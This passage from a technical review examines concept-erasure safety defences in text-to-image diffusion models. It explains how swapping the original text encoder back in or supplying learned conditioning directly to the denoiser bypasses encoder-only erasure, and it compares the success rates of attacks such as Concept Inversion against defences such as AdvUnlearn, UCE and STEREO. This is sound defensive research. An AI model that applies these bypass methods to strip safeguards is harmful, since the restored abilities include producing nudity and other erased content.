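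| AdvUnlearn, trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |
| AdvUnlearn, trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| TEA, trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | 66.24% | 24.51% |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues searched for new prompts, while Farashah and colleagues used ready-made ones. That row probably also understates the protection. When Farashah and colleagues looked at FLUX pictures that the nudity detector had flagged after the transfer, they found clothed people with visible shoulders, midriffs and upper chests, which had triggered the detector. The problem was clearest with the Ring-A-Bell prompts, whose success rate after the transfer was still 48.10% according to the detector but 16.46% according to the vision-language model used as a second judge. By that second measure, the Ring-A-Bell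 rate had been 46.84% before the transfer, and the rates for the other two sets of prompts were below 1% after it.

A defense can also replace just one of a model's text encoders. FLUX.1-dev takes a single summary vector from CLIP and a sequence of token-level vectors from T5. Lee and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder with their retrained version and left T5 unchanged. On one group of Ring-A-Bell prompts, attack success fell from 88.42% to 37.89%, and images matched ordinary prompts as well as before. A CLIP encoder edited with another method, Diff-QuickFix, reduced attack success only to 57.89%. They conclude that encoder-based erasure doesn't automatically transfer well.

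The transfers work because the developers of robust encoders deliberately preserve the original system of coordinates. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, wrote this down as an explicit requirement. Let $t^*$ be an unsafe sentence, $c(t^*)$ the same sentence with the unsafe content removed, $\mathcal T_0$ the original encoder and $\mathcal T$ the new one. They require

$$\mathcal T(t^*)\approx\mathcal T(c(t^*))\approx\mathcal T_0(c(t^*)).$$

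The first approximation makes the encoder ignore the unsafe content. The second keeps the embeddings of harmless text close to the original encoder's, so that the new encoder can be connected to models "trained on the basis of" the old one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new encoder reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 35.7% to 22.2% on prompts from real users, and from 26.2% to 3.6% on test prompts that Poppi and colleagues generated. AdvUnlearn and TEA also keep their encoders compatible with the old denoiser, AdvUnlearn by penalizing changed noise predictions and TEA with a preservation loss.

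A denoiser that works with a retrained encoder it was not trained with has no check on where its conditioning comes from. The compatibility that lets a developer add a robust encoder without retraining the denoiser also lets an attacker remove it. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) had already used this modularity for an attack. It hid triggers in a text encoder so that certain inputs produced pictures of the attacker's choosing, then put an altered encoder into an image-search application without further changes. It also suggested that the same technique could erase words related to nudity or violence from an encoder.

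The weaker results for DreamShaper and Protogen show that an encoder is robust only in combination with a particular denoiser, because the denoiser determines which conditioning is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the models' dissimilarity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the one-number example, another denoiser might show the concept at 5 and above instead of 7 and above. A prompt that the robust encoder sends to 5.5 would then be safe with the original denoiser but unsafe with the new one.

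### Where the premises could fail

The first premise is false for a hosted service and true by definition for a downloaded model, although researchers often test attackers who make little use of the freedom a download gives them. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retrains a text encoder to redirect unsafe prompts to harmless ones. It rejects external safety filters for open models because users can easily remove them "at the code level". The attacker it considers can switch off such filters and write adversarial prompts, but lacks the data and computing power to retrain the model. But someone who can switch off a filter can also load a different encoder, which requires neither data nor training.

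Farashah and colleagues limit their scope similarly. They leave for future work attackers who modify the weights, in particular by fine-tuning the model to relearn the concept. An encoder bypass falls between prompt attacks and weight modification, since it neither goes through the prompt nor requires fine-tuning.

Pham and colleagues forbid their attacker to modify the weights, and swapping out the whole text encoder arguably breaks this rule. But the attacker can instead compute the conditioning in a separate program and pass it to the released denoiser, which leaves every file in the release unchanged.

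Under the second premise, the denoiser can process any array of the right shape, but most such arrays would yield nothing useful, so the attacker has to supply ones that do. If the model has several encoders, the attacker must also supply every input the denoiser expects. Swapping the original encoders back in meets both conditions, because they produce the right kind of array for every input.

The third premise holds for every defence that retrains only the encoder, but fails when the developer has also erased the concept from the denoiser. On FLUX, Lee and colleagues combined their robust CLIP encoder with denoisers edited by other methods. For the first group of Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate was 41.05% with ESD alone and 12.63% with the robust encoder added. With EraseAnything, a newer denoiser method, adding the encoder reduced the rate from 29.47% to 3.16%. By the same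 reasoning as before, putting the original CLIP encoder back would return these rates to 41.05% and 29.47%, removing the robust encoder's protection but leaving the denoiser's.

### Binding the encoder to the denoiser

A developer might try to make the denoiser work only with the released encoder, most obviously by adding a check that the conditioning came from it. But the check would be software on the attacker's machine, as easy to remove as the safety filters that Zhao and colleagues dismiss.

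A secret change of coordinates would be harder to remove, because it would be part of the weights. Choose an invertible matrix $A$ of 768 × 768 numbers and retrain or edit the encoder so that it outputs $z'=Az$ instead of $z$ at each position. Then fold the inverse into the denoiser's cross-attention layers:

$$W_K'=W_KA^{-1},\qquad W_V'=W_VA^{-1}.$$

The keys are unchanged, since $W_K'z'=W_KA^{-1}Az=W_Kz$, and so are the values. The matched pair therefore produces the same pictures as before, and generation takes no longer. If an attacker swaps the original encoder back in, however, the denoiser treats its output $z$ as though it were $A^{-1}z$, so the swap will probably produce nonsense.

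Choosing the conditioning directly still succeeds. Write $h'$ for the chance of the concept with the altered denoiser. Then $h'(z')=h^*(A^{-1}z')$, and because $A$ is invertible, every old array has a counterpart in the new coordinates. It follows that

$$\sup_{z'\in\mathcal Z}h'(z')=\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h^*(z).$$

In the one-number example, the developer could reverse the denoiser's scale so that it treats each number as 10 minus that number. The concept now appears at 3 and below. The original encoder still maps the concept's name to 8, which the altered denoiser treats as the old 2, so the chance of the concept appearing is 0.02. If an attacker enters 2 directly, the chance is 0.95.

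The matrix isn't much of a secret either. The released encoder has to output conditioning in the new coordinates, so anyone who downloads the model gets a network that produces them. The original encoder, which is public, produces the old coordinates. This kind of binding would make the attacker work harder and might deter casual users, but it wouldn't remove any capability from the denoiser.

Joint retraining could produce a more complicated private code than a single matrix. A developer would train the encoder and the denoiser together until they worked only with each other. If the denoiser can still draw the concept from some conditioning after this training, an attacker who finds that conditioning will get the concept, just as with the matrix. The developer could also train the denoiser to draw something harmless whenever it receives the original encoder's output for the concept. This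 would stop the swap by erasing the concept inside the denoiser, so the third premise would no longer apply.

Researchers have built models that work only with a secret key, mostly to protect the owner's commercial interests. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, calls this model locking and finds such preventive safeguards much less developed than methods for proving ownership afterwards. In an early example, *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers and segmentation models on edited pictures so that they perform properly only on inputs edited with the same key prompt. *PCDiff* (2025) gives a diffusion model extra layers that take a key along with the image features, and a wrong key degrades the picture.

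*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the scheme most similar to the secret coordinates. Its layers need a correcting coefficient to work properly. The scheme splits this coefficient into two factors, stores one in the weights and derives the other from a master key that the owner keeps. Without the key, the published model can't make the correction. Unlike the matrix $A$, the missing factor isn't in the files, so the scheme does protect against someone who only copies them.

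However, a key only controls who can use the model. If a developer wants the public to use it, the public needs the key, and anyone with the key can supply any conditioning, including conditioning that produces harmful pictures. If the developer instead keeps the key on a server and runs the protected layers there, the model becomes a partly hosted service. The attacker then no longer has the whole model, so the first premise fails.

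*Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) uses the prompt to carry a watermark message as well as a description, and to control how well the decoder reconstructs the image. This links the input to two later parts of the model, which is closer to what binding would require, but the method is meant to trace images and control access. If the control signal reaches those parts as numbers, an attacker with an authorised prompt could presumably reuse it with other conditioning.

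Two further proposals use encryption to protect images in a public model. *Adapter Shield* (2025) encrypts the embedding of a picture so that only people with the password can use it to generate new images. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) builds a key into the process that turns an image into noise and back. With the wrong key, the reconstruction is badly distorted, even though all the model's weights are public. Both protect a particular person's image, which the attacker doesn't have. An erased concept is different because the ability to draw it is already in the attacker's copy of the denoiser's weights.

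### Who makes the argument, and the objections to it

The four-step argument combines points that different researchers made for different purposes. The invariance of $h^*$ comes from Farashah and colleagues, who use it as a step towards a guarantee for prompts, not as a warning about bypasses. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* makes the general point that when all parameters are public, an adversary can download the model, and protections that assume a hidden model no longer work. *TINA* (2026) criticises most earlier attacks on erased models for assuming that the model's abilities are accessible only through text conditioning.

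Defenders of robust encoders can reply that they only claimed to protect against unsafe prompts. Hu and colleagues define their goal as preventing harmful images when the model receives such prompts, and they leave the denoiser unchanged to preserve image quality. An encoder bypass doesn't contradict their measurements. This reply is correct, but it means that the results apply only to prompts and not to everything the released weights can generate.

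Swapping the encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives an attacker nothing new, because it only rebuilds a model that anyone can download. The bypass argument matters in practice when the released denoiser isn't available in an undefended form, for example when a company trains a new denoiser and publishes it only with a robust version of a public encoder.

A more technical objection is that an attack shouldn't count if it uses an embedding that no prompt can produce. *SafeGuider* (2025) comes close to this position. It describes a text-side safeguard for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 87.22% to 0.46%. In another test, attackers who knew how the safeguard worked got past it by altering the embedding of the end marker. *SafeGuider* notes that the altered embedding "cannot be translated back into a valid prompt". That matters a great deal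 if the attacker has to type a prompt into a website, but it doesn't protect a downloaded model, because the denoiser can use the altered embedding without a corresponding prompt.

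## What tests with learned embeddings do and do not show

Researchers use the term "embedding attack" for two different inputs. A learned token vector replaces a word in the prompt and passes through the text encoder. Learned conditioning is an array that goes straight to the denoiser, so testing a robust encoder against learned token vectors doesn't measure what happens when an attacker bypasses the encoder.

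Papers often don't make clear where the learned embedding enters the model. The best-known attack of this kind is Concept Inversion, by Pham and colleagues, which later papers abbreviate to CCE. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes it as inverting the erased concept into the model's "text-embedding space", which could mean the input to the text encoder or the input to the denoiser. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they need access to the diffusion model, not by where the embedding enters. It also describes MMA-Diffusion as working in the embedding space of CLIP's text encoder, although that attack produces an ordinary prompt.

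### Where the vector enters

The difference is easier to see with the robust encoder split into its lookup table and its layers. Let $e(p)$ be the token vectors that the table gives for a prompt $p$, and let $\ell'$ be the retrained layers, so that $\tau'(p)=\ell'(e(p))$. With $h^*$ again the chance that the denoiser shows the concept,

$$\max_{p}h^*\big(\ell'(e(p))\big)\ \le\ \sup_{E}h^*\big(\ell'(E)\big)\ \le\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h^*(z),$$

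where $E$ is any array of token vectors and $z$ is any conditioning. The first inequality holds because every prompt corresponds to some array of token vectors, and the second because whatever the layers put out is itself conditioning.

Retraining the encoder changes $\ell'$, so it can lower the first two quantities but not the last, which doesn't depend on the encoder. In the earlier one-number example, a made-up token might make the robust encoder output 7.5, where the concept appears, although no prompt does. The developer could retrain the encoder until no token vector did so, but an attacker who gives the denoiser 8 directly would still succeed.

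### What Concept Inversion varies

As Pham and colleagues describe it, their attack falls in the middle of the inequality. They add a placeholder word to the vocabulary and learn its vector from example pictures of the concept, a technique Gal and colleagues developed for personal objects. The attack "relies solely on the existing components of the post-erasure diffusion models" and doesn't change their weights. So if the released model has a robust encoder, the learned vector passes through it.

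The placeholder also behaves like a word. When Pham and colleagues put it into sentences describing new scenes, the erased models placed the concept in those scenes about as well as the original model did. The encoder was mixing the learned vector with the words around it.

An attacker who learns a single embedding vector has much less freedom than one who chooses the conditioning directly, because the vector has 768 numbers and the conditioning has 59,136. The encoder's attention is masked, so the learned vector can't affect the conditioning at earlier positions, and it affects later positions only through the encoder's layers.

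Most of the seven methods that Pham and colleagues attacked leave the text encoder unchanged, so their experiments mainly tested edited denoisers and altered guidance. A defence such as AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. They also used vectors learned on erased models to produce the erased concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but this finding doesn't carry over to such a defence. Two models that share an encoder turn a vector into the same conditioning. The original encoder would turn a vector learned through AdvUnlearn's encoder into different conditioning, which might not produce the concept.

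### AdvUnlearn against a learned token vector

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with Concept Inversion and with three attacks that produce ordinary text. UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search used to get the AdvUnlearn results given earlier, was the most successful of the three text attacks for every concept.

| Erased concept | Best attack through text | Learned token vector |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
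| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

For style and objects, AdvUnlearn had looked close to solved. With a learned vector, between a quarter and a half of the attempts succeed.

AdvUnlearn's own training uses learned token vectors, so unfamiliarity with this kind of input does not fully explain the weakness. In each round, Zhang and colleagues place such a vector in front of the concept's name and train the encoder to resist the combination. The form of this training attack matters a great deal. The prompt search later succeeded 21.13% of the time with this method, compared with 36.63% when they replaced the name with the vector and 45.07% when they added the vector to the name's own vector. Concept Inversion builds its vector in another way, from pictures of the concept.

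Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the flexibility of a learned vector, which can take any value, while a word in the vocabulary has one of 49,408 vectors. A learned vector does allow more options at a single position, but the prompt search changes several tokens at once, so neither attack can try everything the other can. In *TINA*'s tests, the continuous search did worse than the prompt search against several edited denoisers.

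The unchanged denoiser probably explains part of the result. Nothing after the text encoder blocks the concept, so any token vector will make the model generate it if the vector gets the retrained layers to produce conditioning close to what the original encoder gave for that concept.

Zhang and colleagues add that this kind of attack can represent objects absent from the model's training data. If so, a successful attack might show only that the vector added a concept the model lacked. To check for this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one with a digit left out. They also compared common and probably absent concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The technique worked significantly worse when the training data didn't represent the concept well. There is little doubt that AdvUnlearn's denoiser can still draw nudity, churches and the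 other target concepts, because it could do so before the defence and has not changed since.

### Two results for the same attack

A second test of AdvUnlearn gave much higher figures. *TINA*, published in March 2026, ran Concept Inversion as a baseline for its own text-free attack.

| Test of AdvUnlearn | Zhang and colleagues | *TINA* |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13% | 23.24% |
| Nudity, P4D (another prompt search) | 19.72% | 18.31% |
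| Nudity, Concept Inversion | 39.44% | 76.76% |
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 2% | 2% |
| Van Gogh, Concept Inversion | 28% | 44% |

According to the second set of figures, AdvUnlearn was the weakest of the eight defences tested against Concept Inversion for both nudity and Van Gogh's style, although it was among the strongest against text-based attacks.

The two nudity figures for Concept Inversion correspond to 56 and 109 successes in 142 attempts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The Van Gogh figures correspond to 14 and 22 successes in 50 attempts, a difference that chance could explain.

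The image model and the method of judging images are unlikely to explain the gap. Both papers start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, detect nudity with NudeNet, and identify style with the same type of image classifier, fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection. *TINA* chose defences with public code, so it could have tested either Zhang and colleagues' released encoder or a newly trained copy. But a weaker copy or more lenient judging should also have raised the results for prompt attacks, and those nearly match across the two papers.

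The example pictures are a more likely cause. *TINA* learned its nudity vector from 142 pictures made by the original model, then tested the vector on the prompts that had produced them. Zhang and colleagues say only that they used multiple images of the concept. A vector learned from pictures made from the test prompts could well do better than one learned from other pictures, but nobody has tested whether this accounts for a gap of 37 percentage points.

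The gap may also come from an error. The supplement to *TINA* lists Concept Inversion among the attacks that AdvUnlearn and two other defences "almost entirely mitigated", which contradicts the 76.76% in its own table. The gap remains unexplained, and the safest reading is that a learned token vector restores nudity in at least about 40% of attempts.

The Van Gogh figures may also be a poor measure of whether the style has come back. *TINA* found that the vector, learned from six generated pictures, often mixed the painter's style with his face, so many of the resulting pictures were portraits of Van Gogh. A style classifier may accept or reject such portraits for reasons that have little to do with his style. For objects, the only results are from Zhang and colleagues, because *TINA* didn't include AdvUnlearn in its object tests.

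### What "white-box" permits

In computer security, a white-box attacker can see the inside of the system. In tests of robust encoders, however, the attacker is rarely free to run the system's parts in any combination. The attacker may use the weights and gradients (how each small change in the input would change the result) only to find a better input of a permitted kind.

Farashah and colleagues first describe their white-box attackers as having "full model access". In their discussion of limitations, they specify that attackers act on the model only through its inputs, and that white-box attackers optimise prompts with access to parameters and gradients. The three white-box attacks they ran, UnlearnDiffAtk and versions of MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, all search for prompts. Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasure in the text encoder is more robust against adversarial attacks. Their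 evidence supports this for attacks through text, but they report no test of TEA with learned token vectors or learned conditioning.

The results can therefore look more general than they are. In the celebrity test described earlier, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% of the time against both AdvUnlearn and DES, which is two successes for TEA and three for each of the others. All three defences retrain only the encoder, so an attacker with the access this test assumes could have loaded the original encoder and asked for the celebrity by name.

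P4D is an even clearer case. According to *TINA*, this attack needs both the original model and the defended one. It looks for a prompt that makes the defended model predict the same noise as the original model does for the forbidden request. Against an encoder defence, the attacker therefore already has the original encoder and uses it to compute the forbidden conditioning. The test requires the attacker to find a prompt that gets a similar result through the robust encoder, instead of giving that conditioning directly to the denoiser. The 19.72% that Zhang and colleagues report for P4D against AdvUnlearn measures how hard it is to find such a prompt.

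| Test | What the attacker can use | What the attacker supplies | Does the robust encoder process it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made prompts | Nothing from the defended model | Text | Yes |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Defended model's weights, example pictures | Text | Yes |
| P4D | Weights of the defended and original models | Text | Yes |
| Concept Inversion | Defended model's weights, example pictures | Text with a learned token vector | Yes |
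| Learned conditioning | Denoiser's weights, example pictures | Conditioning | No |
| Encoder swap | Original encoder | Ordinary text | No |

Restricting attacks to text makes sense for a service whose weights have leaked but whose servers accept only text prompts. An attacker could study the leaked copy and then attack the service with text. If the service also let users upload learned word embeddings, Concept Inversion would be the right test. Someone who runs a downloaded model faces neither restriction.

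### The nearest thing to a bypass test

One study appears to have given learned conditioning to a model with a robust encoder. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) compared two ways of learning what it calls prompt embeddings. It made 500 embeddings with each method and generated one picture from each embedding. It notes that for AdvUnlearn, the task "collapses" to finding an embedding that makes the original diffusion model show the concept. That would be true only if the embedding went directly to the denoiser. If it had passed through AdvUnlearn's encoder, the search would still have had to account for the retrained layers.

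The study also states that such an embedding is guaranteed to exist, in line with the bypass argument. But the attack's success rate against AdvUnlearn was "not necessarily higher" than against methods that edit the denoiser, which surprised the researchers because the setting seemed easier to attack.

This result doesn't refute the bypass argument, because an encoder swap needs no search, and a search can miss suitable conditioning that exists. The success rate then reflects the quality of the search. The result does matter for a model whose original encoder is secret, since it suggests that finding good conditioning from scratch isn't trivial.

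The classifier can also limit the success rate. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* found less difference between its two methods when the classifier was already poor at recognising the original model's pictures. Pham and colleagues' classifier recognised a French horn in 99.3% of the pictures that the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when asked for one. For a cassette player the figure was 6.4%, so even a perfect bypass would score badly.

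### The missing test

Apparently nobody has published a measurement of the encoder swap. A researcher could take a model with a robust encoder, put the original encoder back, and compare its pictures pixel by pixel with those the undefended model generates from the same prompts and starting noise. If the bypass argument is right, the two sets will match. This check would need no classifier or example pictures, so it would avoid the uncertainties behind the two Concept Inversion results. If the pictures differed clearly, some other part of the release must have changed, most likely the denoiser, and the defence would not be the encoder-only defence its developers described.

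The argument implies that learned conditioning will have the same success rate against AdvUnlearn, TEA, DES and the undefended model, as long as all four have the same denoiser and the experimenter uses the same search and the same neutral conditioning for guidance. It doesn't imply a particular rate, because that depends on the search.

Comparing learned conditioning with Concept Inversion on the same AdvUnlearn model would show how well the search for conditioning arrays works. An attacker could directly supply any array that the robust encoder produces from a learned token vector. If learned conditioning did worse than learned token vectors, the search would have missed arrays that work, and its low success rate would not be evidence about the denoiser.

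## Whether erasure inside the denoiser closes the gap

If a developer retrains only the text encoder, the denoiser keeps every ability it had. To protect a model that people can download, the developer therefore has to change the denoiser. Even that may not be enough, because an edited denoiser can still generate the concept when given conditioning that the edit didn't cover.

Let $h_\theta(z)$ be the chance that a denoiser with weights $\theta$ draws the concept from conditioning $z$. For the original weights this is $h^*(z)$. Developers who edit the denoiser usually leave the original encoder $\tau$ in place. With $\ell$ for that encoder's layers and $E$ for any array of token vectors,

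$$\max_{p}h_\theta(\tau(p))\ \le\ \sup_{E}h_\theta(\ell(E))\ \le\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h_\theta(z).$$

The three quantities are the best results an attacker can get from a prompt, from learned token vectors and from conditioning of any kind. The same ordering held for encoder defences, but retraining the encoder could not lower the third quantity. Here all three depend on $\theta$, so an edit to the denoiser can lower them all. The edit is enough against someone who chooses the conditioning only if the third quantity becomes small. A successful attack proves that it isn't small, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is, because the search may have missed conditioning that works.

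A clear advantage of denoiser defences is that an attacker gains nothing new by swapping in the original encoder, because the defences' text tests already use it. If a prompt search succeeds 8% of the time against an edited denoiser, it will still succeed 8% of the time after the swap.

In the one-number example, the original denoiser draws the concept at 7 and above, and the original encoder maps the concept's name to 8. Suppose the developer retrains the denoiser until the chance of drawing the concept at 8 falls from 0.95 to 0.02. Typing the name now rarely produces the concept, even with the original encoder, but the chance at 9 may still be 0.95.

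### A filter stored in the denoiser

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) shows why knowing which file an edit changes isn't enough. Introduced by Rohit Gandikota, Hadas Orgad and colleagues in 2023, it edits the denoiser's cross-attention matrices with a formula instead of a training run. Pham and colleagues describe it as changing the keys and values for the concepts to be edited while keeping changes to a set of preserved concepts small.

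Let $c_i$ be the conditioning vector of a concept to erase, $s_i$ the vector of its substitute (for example, "art" for "Van Gogh"), and $p_j$ the vector of a concept to preserve. For each key or value matrix $W$, the edit chooses the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\|W'c_i-Ws_i\|^2+\sum_j\|W'p_j-Wp_j\|^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|^2.$$

The first term gives each erased concept the output that the old matrix gave its substitute. The second preserves the other concepts. The third keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and it also guarantees a unique solution when the listed vectors don't span all 768 dimensions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

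$$W'\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)=W\Big(\sum_i s_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big),$$

and therefore

$$W'=WA,\qquad A=\Big(\sum_i s_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the concept vectors and $\lambda$, not on $W$. If the developer uses the same concepts and settings throughout, every edited key and value matrix is therefore the old one multiplied by the same $A$. This result is derived from the formula rather than from experiments, and it holds only if each target is the old output for some substitute.

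Since $W'z=W(Az)$, the edited denoiser treats $z$ exactly as the original denoiser treats $Az$. The edit is a linear filter on the conditioning, followed by the original denoiser:

$$h_\theta(z)=h^*(Az).$$

As before, this assumes that the neutral conditioning for guidance passes through the same filter. The developer could instead apply $A$ to the text encoder's output and leave the denoiser alone. Both versions would produce the same picture for every prompt, but swapping the encoder would remove the filter only if it were stored in the encoder.

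How much the denoiser can still draw depends on whether $A$ is invertible. If it is, every array that could reach the old matrices can still reach them from some input, and

$$\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h_\theta(z)=\sup_{z\in\mathcal Z}h^*(z).$$

For a single erased concept $c$ with substitute $s$, the determinant shows when this holds. With $D=\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}+\lambda I$,

$$\det A=\frac{1+c^{\top}D^{-1}s}{1+c^{\top}D^{-1}c}.$$

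When $\lambda$ is positive, this is zero only if $c^{\top}D^{-1}s$ equals exactly $-1$. Otherwise, the denoiser can still produce every picture it could before the edit.

A case with two numbers shows what the filter does. Let the erased concept be $(1,0)$ and its substitute $(0,1)$, which the developer also wants to preserve. With $\lambda=0.1$,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

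The concept's name now becomes $(0.09,\,0.91)$, almost the same as the substitute, which doesn't change. The filter shrinks the first number to one eleventh of its size but doesn't remove it. With $\lambda=0$, the top row would be all zeros, and no conditioning could restore the first number. Formulas of this kind can therefore remove a direction completely, but with the usual small stabilising term they only weaken it. The algebra shows that some conditioning can restore the first number when $\lambda>0$, but not how easy that conditioning is to find.

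### The 2023 results

Pham and colleagues had reached a similar view by experiment. They attacked seven erasure methods with Concept Inversion, the learned token vector described earlier. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten kinds of object. It was 77.9% for the original model.

| Method | What it changes | Object's name | Learned token vector |
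|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Cross-attention matrices | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Cross-attention layers | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Ablating Concepts | Model weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | Model weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | Guidance only | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Guidance only | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The same thing happened with other kinds of concept. For two celebrities, the average recognition rate rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. For artists' styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched real examples, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7. For nudity, the average number of exposed body parts across 4,703 pictures rose from 26 to 171, more than the 100 the original model produced. The excess probably arose because the attack added the learned vector to every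 prompt, including those that didn't ask for nudity.

Pham and colleagues concluded that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". The average results support this better than the results for individual objects. The attack on Forget-Me-Not recovered no churches or English springers, and it recovered chain saws in only 0.2% of pictures. Forget-Me-Not may have erased these objects thoroughly, or it may have damaged the model so much that the model could no longer draw much of anything. The object tests don't measure general picture quality, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

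They concluded that the methods perform "input filtering", meaning that the models respond differently to the concept's name and related prompts, which are the inputs developers had mainly tested, but can still draw the concept. This is plainly true of Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, since neither changes any weights. It is literally true of UCE because of the factorisation. ESD changes the weights in a less regular way, so the diagnosis there is based on how the model behaves.

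Two later experiments support it for ESD. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) searched for vectors that would produce Van Gogh's style at set distances from the vector for his name. ESD blocked the style for vectors close to the name, but the model still produced it from vectors further away.

Erasure also misses some ordinary words. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the noise that the denoiser predicted for "nudity" and four related words before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved well away from the originals, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. Even without an attack, the erased model still produced nudity for 20.42% of a set of nudity-related prompts.

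### Training the denoiser on more than the name

A natural response is to train the denoiser on a wider range of inputs, as AdvUnlearn does with the encoder. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, trained the denoiser on conditioning close to that of the concept's name. Their method, RACE, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,z_e+\delta)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2\right],\qquad |\delta_k|\le 0.1\ \text{for every number } k,$$

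with $z_e$ and $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ as in ESD. At each training step, a search picks the change $\delta$ that does most to bring the concept back. To keep this affordable, the search looks at a single step of the denoising process. Kim and colleagues had found that even an attack at one step could restore nudity in an ESD model.

Compared with ESD alone, RACE reduced the success of UnlearnDiffAtk, the main prompt search in these comparisons, from 80% to 47% for nudity, from 68% to 38% for churches and from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style. It did little for less clearly defined subjects, where success fell from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal activity. RACE also reduced picture quality, raising the nudity model's FID from 18.88 to 25.16. When Kim and colleagues also erased the three words closest to "nudity", the FID rose to 30.97 but attack success fell only from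 47% to 46%. RACE damaged neighbouring concepts too. After it erased parachutes, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of pictures, down from 57% with ESD.

The bound of 0.1 limits the range of conditioning this training covers. In the one-number example, it is like training the denoiser on everything from 7.5 to 8.5. The edit may also work at 9, since neural networks often generalise beyond their training data, but the loss doesn't enforce this. A learned token vector can produce conditioning well outside RACE's range. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that such vectors brought nudity back in 71.13% of attempts against RACE.

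STEREO, which Koushik Srivatsan and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this attack directly. According to Yin and colleagues, it trains the denoiser on token vectors that Concept Inversion finds. In their test, the same kind of attack succeeded only 5.63% of the time for nudity. In March 2026, *TINA* reported 16.90% for nudity, 4% for Van Gogh's style and 2% for tench.

The two nudity figures correspond to 8 and 24 successes in 142 attempts, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *TINA* also reports a higher figure for AdvUnlearn than Yin and colleagues do, 76.76% against 57.75%, which suggests that its version of the attack is stronger. STEREO did far better than AdvUnlearn in both tests. But both use the attack that STEREO trains against, so they show that the training worked, not how STEREO would do against a different search or against conditioning that no token vector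 can produce.

S-GRACE, the method Yin and colleagues propose, is a useful comparison because it retrains the text encoder. It searches for token vectors that still represent the concept, then trains the encoder to map them to something similar but harmless. This takes four minutes. In their tests for nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 12.68% of the time against S-GRACE and 30.99% against STEREO. An attack with a learned token vector succeeds 59.86% of the time against S-GRACE, more often than against STEREO. Yin and colleagues attribute this to their quick search, which represents the concept less accurately than the slower one in Concept Inversion. S-GRACE also leaves the denoiser unchanged, so replacing the encoder would remove its protection entirely.

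| Defence | Network retrained | Inputs it trains on | Nudity with a learned token vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | The concept's name | 74.65% |
| RACE | Denoiser | Conditioning within 0.1 of the name's in every number | 71.13% |
| STEREO | Denoiser | Token vectors found by Concept Inversion | 5.63% and 16.90% |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 32 token vectors from a quicker search | 59.86% |

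The ESD figure is from *TINA* and those for RACE and S-GRACE are from Yin and colleagues, so small differences between rows mean little.

### A denoiser that resists prompts

AdvUnlearn's tests had suggested that making the encoder robust against text attacks reduces picture quality less than making the denoiser robust. AEGIS weakens that conclusion. Li and colleagues argue that ESD's target is part of the problem, because ESD steers away from the word "nudity", which may lie far from the centre of the group of related words. AEGIS replaces the word's conditioning in the target formula with a learned vector, which it keeps updating to stay near that centre.

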